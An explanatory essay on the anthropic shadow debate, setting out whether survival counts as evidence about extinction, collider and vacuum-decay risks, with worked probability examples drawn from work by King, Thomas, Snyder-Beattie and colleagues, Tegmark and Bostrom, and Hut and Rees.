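Some people find the shadow most convincing when a string of accidents seems to have saved us from a danger. In 2008, a mechanical failure shut down the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, soon after it started up. Some suggested that a working collider would have destroyed the Earth, so only people in worlds where it broke down were left to discuss it. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would take 10, 20 or 50 failures before one considered this explanation. He also asked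 whether, after 100 failures, one should keep the collider ready and switch it on only after a disaster such as a nuclear terrorist attack, hoping to find oneself in a world where the disaster had not happened.

If a deadly collider is no more likely to break down than a harmless one, breakdowns are not evidence that a collider is deadly. Vladimir Nesov's *No Anthropic Evidence* illustrates this with a game. Someone tosses a hidden coin and loads a gun if it lands tails. In each round, you may toss a coin of your own. If it lands heads, you are safe for that round. If it lands tails, the trigger is pulled, and you die if the gun is loaded and go free if it is not. You may also quit, but then you have a 75% chance of being shot.

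After 1,000 heads in a row, the chance that the gun is loaded is still 50%, so you should keep playing. A loaded gun would have killed you on tails, but it doesn't make 1,000 heads any more likely. Nesov concludes that the possibility of dying affects what you can infer only if it changes the probability of what you actually observed.

In practice, 1,000 heads would make anyone suspect the coin. King argued similarly that a long enough series of lucky escapes is evidence for an "anthropic angel", his term for a mechanism that prevents the disaster. The mechanism could be as ordinary as sabotage or a design fault. If a sound collider fails on one attempt in five, ten failures in a row are almost ten million times more probable under a mechanism that always stops it from working than by chance.

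A mechanism of this kind would probably stop the next attempt too, so each escape gives us more reason to expect another. Under the shadow argument, each escape should instead make us more afraid. King noted that nobody would reason that way about a favourite hat. If strange coincidences kept preventing you from losing it, you would suspect that something was protecting it rather than conclude that you were about to lose it.

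### Knowledge that comes too late

One reply to King was that survivors can never use what they learn. It described a game in which a player fires a six-chamber revolver at an antique vase, spinning the drum before each shot, without knowing how many chambers are loaded. Each empty chamber earns a reward. The player may stop at any time and keep the vase, but a bullet destroys it and ends the game. Anyone who thinks it worth firing once will think so again after every empty chamber, since each one can only make the gun seem safer. The player therefore never gets evidence that would be a reason to stop until the vase has been destroyed.

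This is true of the game, but it does not show that the player has learned nothing, because beliefs can change without changing the best action. In a slightly different game, the best action changes too. Suppose that either one or five of the six chambers are loaded, with equal probability, that each empty chamber fired earns 1, and that the vase is worth 4. Firing until the vase breaks earns an average of 5 with one loaded chamber and 0.2 with five, or 2.6 overall, so the player should keep the vase. But if someone forces the player to fire five times and every chamber is empty, the odds are 3,125 to 1 that only one is loaded. Continuing is now worth almost 5, so the player should keep firing.

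Humanity's position is closer to the forced game, because nobody chose to live through past eruptions and impacts. Howard's jar game had the same structure, and ordinary updating did best there too.

King's own reservation about his proof is more serious. The proof requires the planner to exist before the danger, so King admitted that he could not strictly apply it to the Cold War, most of which happened before he was born. He thought it would be very unnatural to suppose that the risks had changed at his birth. That is a good reason to treat earlier dangers the same way, but it is not part of the proof. Nearly all the evidence on supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts predates everyone now alive, and much of it predates any observers. King's argument is therefore weakest against the shadow in the part of the record where SSA can still produce one if there are many similar planets.

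## What the critiques change in published risk estimates

Published estimates of natural risk rely mostly on evidence from long before anyone kept records. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to set an upper limit on the chance that natural causes will end it in any given year. They did not need a list of causes, so their limit covers unknown dangers as well as asteroids and volcanoes.

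### Two hundred thousand years of survival

If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that our species is about 200,000 years old. At a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 14,000 per year, the probability of lasting that long is one in a million. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ it is nearly 1, so the record favours the lower rate by about a million to one. If we require odds of only ten to one, the record is evidence against any rate above one in 87,000 per year. If we start instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, that limit falls to one in 870,000.

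These ratios compare likelihoods, and Thomas points out that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still conclude that the rate is high. He accepts the calculation up to this point but disagrees with the correction that came next.

The record might mislead us if a species needs a long time to become capable of studying it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say a species reaches "observerhood" when it can collect and analyse data on its own survival, for instance by dating fossils. They asked how probable it would be under each rate for humanity to survive at least 200,000 years, given that it reached observerhood before dying out.

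In the simplest model, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, and the correction is always small. Even if observerhood would normally take billions of years, the upper limit on the extinction rate rises only from one in 87,000 to about one in 53,000, because where extinction is frequent, the few species that reach observerhood must do so quickly. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and observerhood after a million, the species that reach observerhood take about 1,000 years on average and so have only a short record behind them. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate.

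The correction becomes drastic if observers take a fixed time, w, to emerge. The adjusted likelihood is then e^(−μ(t − w)), which depends only on the years since observers emerged. If w is 200,000 years and we have only just reached it, the likelihood is 1 whatever the extinction rate, so we cannot use the record to rule out any rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected this model as implausible. With an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, a species would have about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years (they give one in 200 million). They argued that anyone who allows for luck on that scale should also allow for the luck of developing science early. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the timing of such advances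 was not fixed.

Thomas argues that the record is informative even if the timetable was fixed. The adjusted likelihood treats humanity's arrival at observerhood as background, although this arrival is itself strong evidence. If it takes 200,000 years, a species facing the higher rate has one chance in a million of getting there, while a species facing the lower rate is almost sure to. The adjustment also leaves out part of what we know, which is that observerhood came before the present and not at some later date. The likelihood of all the evidence is

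Pr(observerhood by now | survival until now) × e^(−μt)

For natural hazards, the first factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare rates. The original million-to-one ratio reappears in all four models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried.

Thomas argues that what we learn about our past from sciences such as geology and evolutionary biology is good evidence of a low extinction rate. In his view, this holds even if observers were bound to find a long past behind them, because, as in Jack's case, we know that only through those same sciences.

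The published limits therefore hardly change, since they already excluded the one correction that would have invalidated them. They were also checked against evidence that depends much less on our own survival. Fossil estimates of extinction rates for mammals run as high as 1.8 per million species-years, well below one in 14,000 per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The Toba eruption helps test whether humanity was merely lucky. Communities in South Africa thrived through it, and most species of great ape show no collapse in numbers at the time. If humanity had only narrowly survived, we would expect more damage to our relatives.

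### The late formation of the Earth

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids using the Earth's survival as evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom first looked for objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything it touches. We would have detected such an object by its gravity. Also, very old stars are common, even though stars would capture dangerous particles more easily than planets.

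These checks don't work for vacuum decay. Physicists use "vacuum" for the low-energy state that the fields filling space have settled into, and a state with even lower energy may exist. If some region fell into that state, a bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light and change the properties of the particles that make up matter. Observers couldn't see the bubble before it reached them, so they can't look for places that one has already hit.

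Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date to limit how frequent vacuum decay could be. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay is frequent, few regions of space last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers should find themselves on early ones. Let τ be the average time between sterilising events at a given place. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated when observers' planets would have formed by multiplying an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that the region had survived until then. When τ is below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers live on a planet that formed as late as ours, so they ruled out such values at 95% confidence.

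Thomas again objects that this calculation takes the evolution of observers as given. We also know that no decay has reached this place in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The probability of this is e^(−13.7/τ), which falls below 5% when τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. Applying his formula at the two stricter levels that Tegmark and Bostrom used gives the rest of the last column.

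| Confidence | Lower limit on τ from the Earth's late formation | Lower limit on τ from survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

Counting survival nearly halves the highest rate that the evidence allows. However, someone committed to SSA in a very large universe could keep the older limit of 2.5 billion years, because if very many habitable planets all face the same rate of decay, the proportion of observers with a birth date like ours is close to the likelihood that SSA tells us to use.

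The physicist Adrian Kent raised a different objection, which does not involve observers, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, and a black hole that passes through earlier would probably be gone by then. For dangers like these, a high rate does not make late planets rarer compared with early ones, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in the extended version of their paper for spotting loopholes in an earlier draft, and they use the late-formation argument only for vacuum decay, where other evidence fails.

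Kent's point also limits the direct calculation, because we can count all 13.7 billion years only for a danger that would have prevented the Earth from forming. For a danger that can arise only once the planet exists, we can count only the 4.6 billion years since the Earth formed, and the 95% limit on τ drops to about 1.5 billion years.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could trigger vacuum decay. Similar collisions already occur in nature, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) strike the atmosphere and sometimes each other. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that the most violent collisions between two cosmic rays reach about 100 million times the energy of a one-trillion-electronvolt collision, which was roughly what accelerators could manage when he wrote. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 collisions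 at such energies had taken place within our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us. If any had triggered vacuum decay, the resulting bubble should have reached us by now. Since none has, they concluded that the danger from accelerators was negligible.

Ćirković and colleagues accepted that natural collisions far outnumber those in any conceivable accelerator. But they denied that our survival shows natural collisions are harmless, because no one would survive vacuum decay (Q = 0). They found the same error in the 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, which cited the age of the solar system. They preferred the late-formation limit.

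Among critics of the anthropic shadow, Taylor comes closest to addressing whether the critiques restore Hut and Rees's argument about collider risk. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, she says only that the collider case is largely similar to her Cold War model, so the conclusion that they do is an inference, though a short one. If each natural collision has a chance p of causing a disaster, the probability that M of them cause none is about e^(−pM), so p is at most about 3/M at 95% confidence. An accelerator that produces m equivalent collisions then carries a risk of at most about 3m/M, which is tiny if M is vastly larger than m.

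The effect on the published figure is modest. Tegmark and Bostrom combined their limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years with a Brookhaven laboratory safety report's estimate that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. This gave an annual accelerator risk of at most 10⁻¹². Counting survival as evidence, at the same 99.9% confidence, would lower that limit to about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

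The physics matters more. Our survival is evidence that an experiment is safe only to the extent that nature has already performed it. Kent noted that, on sufficiently conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven report shows only that nature is ten times as dangerous as accelerators. Using that ratio would raise either figure a hundredfold. He also denied that 10⁻¹² per year is reassuringly small when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations. In 1984, Hut had to extend the argument to heavy ions, which are much more complex than single particles. He still saw no cause for worry, but thought that better knowledge of the composition of the most energetic cosmic rays would sharpen the limits.

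Someone who accepts SSA and believes there are many planets may still discount survival as evidence about vacuum decay. We can use other evidence without settling that dispute. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) concludes from a theoretical calculation that even the most energetic cosmic-ray collisions are safe. But such calculations extend the standard theory of particles to energies far beyond any experiment, and *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) for that reason urges caution about the claim that a lower vacuum state exists at all.

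### The Earth and other planets

In the online discussion of Thomas's paper, the blogger Scott Alexander asked how it fits with a familiar anthropic argument. Even if 99.9% of planets cannot support life, we are bound to live on one that can, much as in Bostrom's argument about intelligent life. Alexander asked why, if selection can make us overestimate how common life-sustaining conditions are, it can't also make us underestimate how often events that would kill us occur.

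Trammell answered that the long history of life on Earth is evidence that *this* planet has a suitable atmosphere and few deadly eruptions. Neither conclusion extends to other planets. Suppose half of all planets face a 50% risk of sterilisation in each period and the other half face 1%. After ten periods, more than 99.8% of the planets that still have life are of the safer kind. Their inhabitants can infer that their own planet is probably fairly safe, but not that most planets started out that way.

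A selection effect therefore remains for anyone who uses the Earth's record to estimate how often planets in general suffer catastrophes, or how often life lasts long enough to become intelligent. Tegmark and Bostrom described their worry in terms of the "average cosmic neighborhood", which makes it easy to confuse the risk to planets in general with the risk to Earth. The two are the same only for a danger that has the same rate everywhere.

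### What an empty record leaves open

A record without disasters lowers the estimated risk but never proves that it is zero. Suppose that every value of P is equally probable beforehand and that 1,000 periods pass without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule gives the probability of a catastrophe in the next period as the number of past catastrophes plus one, divided by the number of periods plus two, which is 1/1,002. The rule gives the same answer for 1,000 days of Trammell's dry spell.

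The prior affects the estimate far more than the observers do here. Suppose we think there is an even chance that the catastrophe is physically impossible, as vacuum decay may be, and otherwise keep the flat prior. After 1,000 safe periods, the probability that it is possible has fallen to 1/1,002. If it is possible, the risk in the next period is also 1/1,002, so the overall risk is about one in a million. A risk analyst would therefore do better to work on the prior, for instance by studying the physics.

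Survival is also weak evidence about any single safeguard if several would have to fail together. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail in the same trial. Each is equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time, and we observe only whether the disaster happens. A very long run without disaster shows that at least one safeguard is perfect. But the probability that the first one is faulty falls only from 1/2 to 1/3, and further survival will not lower it. If someone then removed the second safeguard, the next trial would have a 1/6 chance of disaster.

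A commenter on King's post, *Anthropically Blind*, offered a similar case as a real anthropic shadow. You die if several coins all land on "one" together, but each coin may or may not be able to land on "one". If there are two coins and you have seen each land on "one", but never both at once, you know that both are able to. The next toss has a one-in-four chance of killing you, although you have survived every toss so far. King agreed with the calculation but pointed out that it would be the same if the coins opened a box with a diamond in it instead of killing you. The lesson is to track each part separately, since one safeguard's failure is informative even when the other held.

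A long record of survival does not show that we are safe from new dangers, either. The blog Cold Button Issues appealed to the anthropic shadow in *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, arguing that people can only ever look back on predictions of doom that failed. The critiques undermine this argument, because surviving a predicted disaster is some evidence that the danger was small. But most of the failed predictions concerned other dangers, which is a simpler reason to take little comfort from them.

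Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise apply their limits only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. If the rate has varied, their method limits only its average over the whole period, and a sharp rise in the last century would barely affect that average. The recent record is too short to rule out such a rise. If nuclear weapons had brought a 1% annual risk of extinction since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026.

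They also compared their limits with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. By his estimate, even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined. The limits remain a useful baseline for older dangers that modern life has made worse, such as diseases that now spread by air travel. Someone who claims that natural disease has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must explain how modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 if we use the record of the whole genus.
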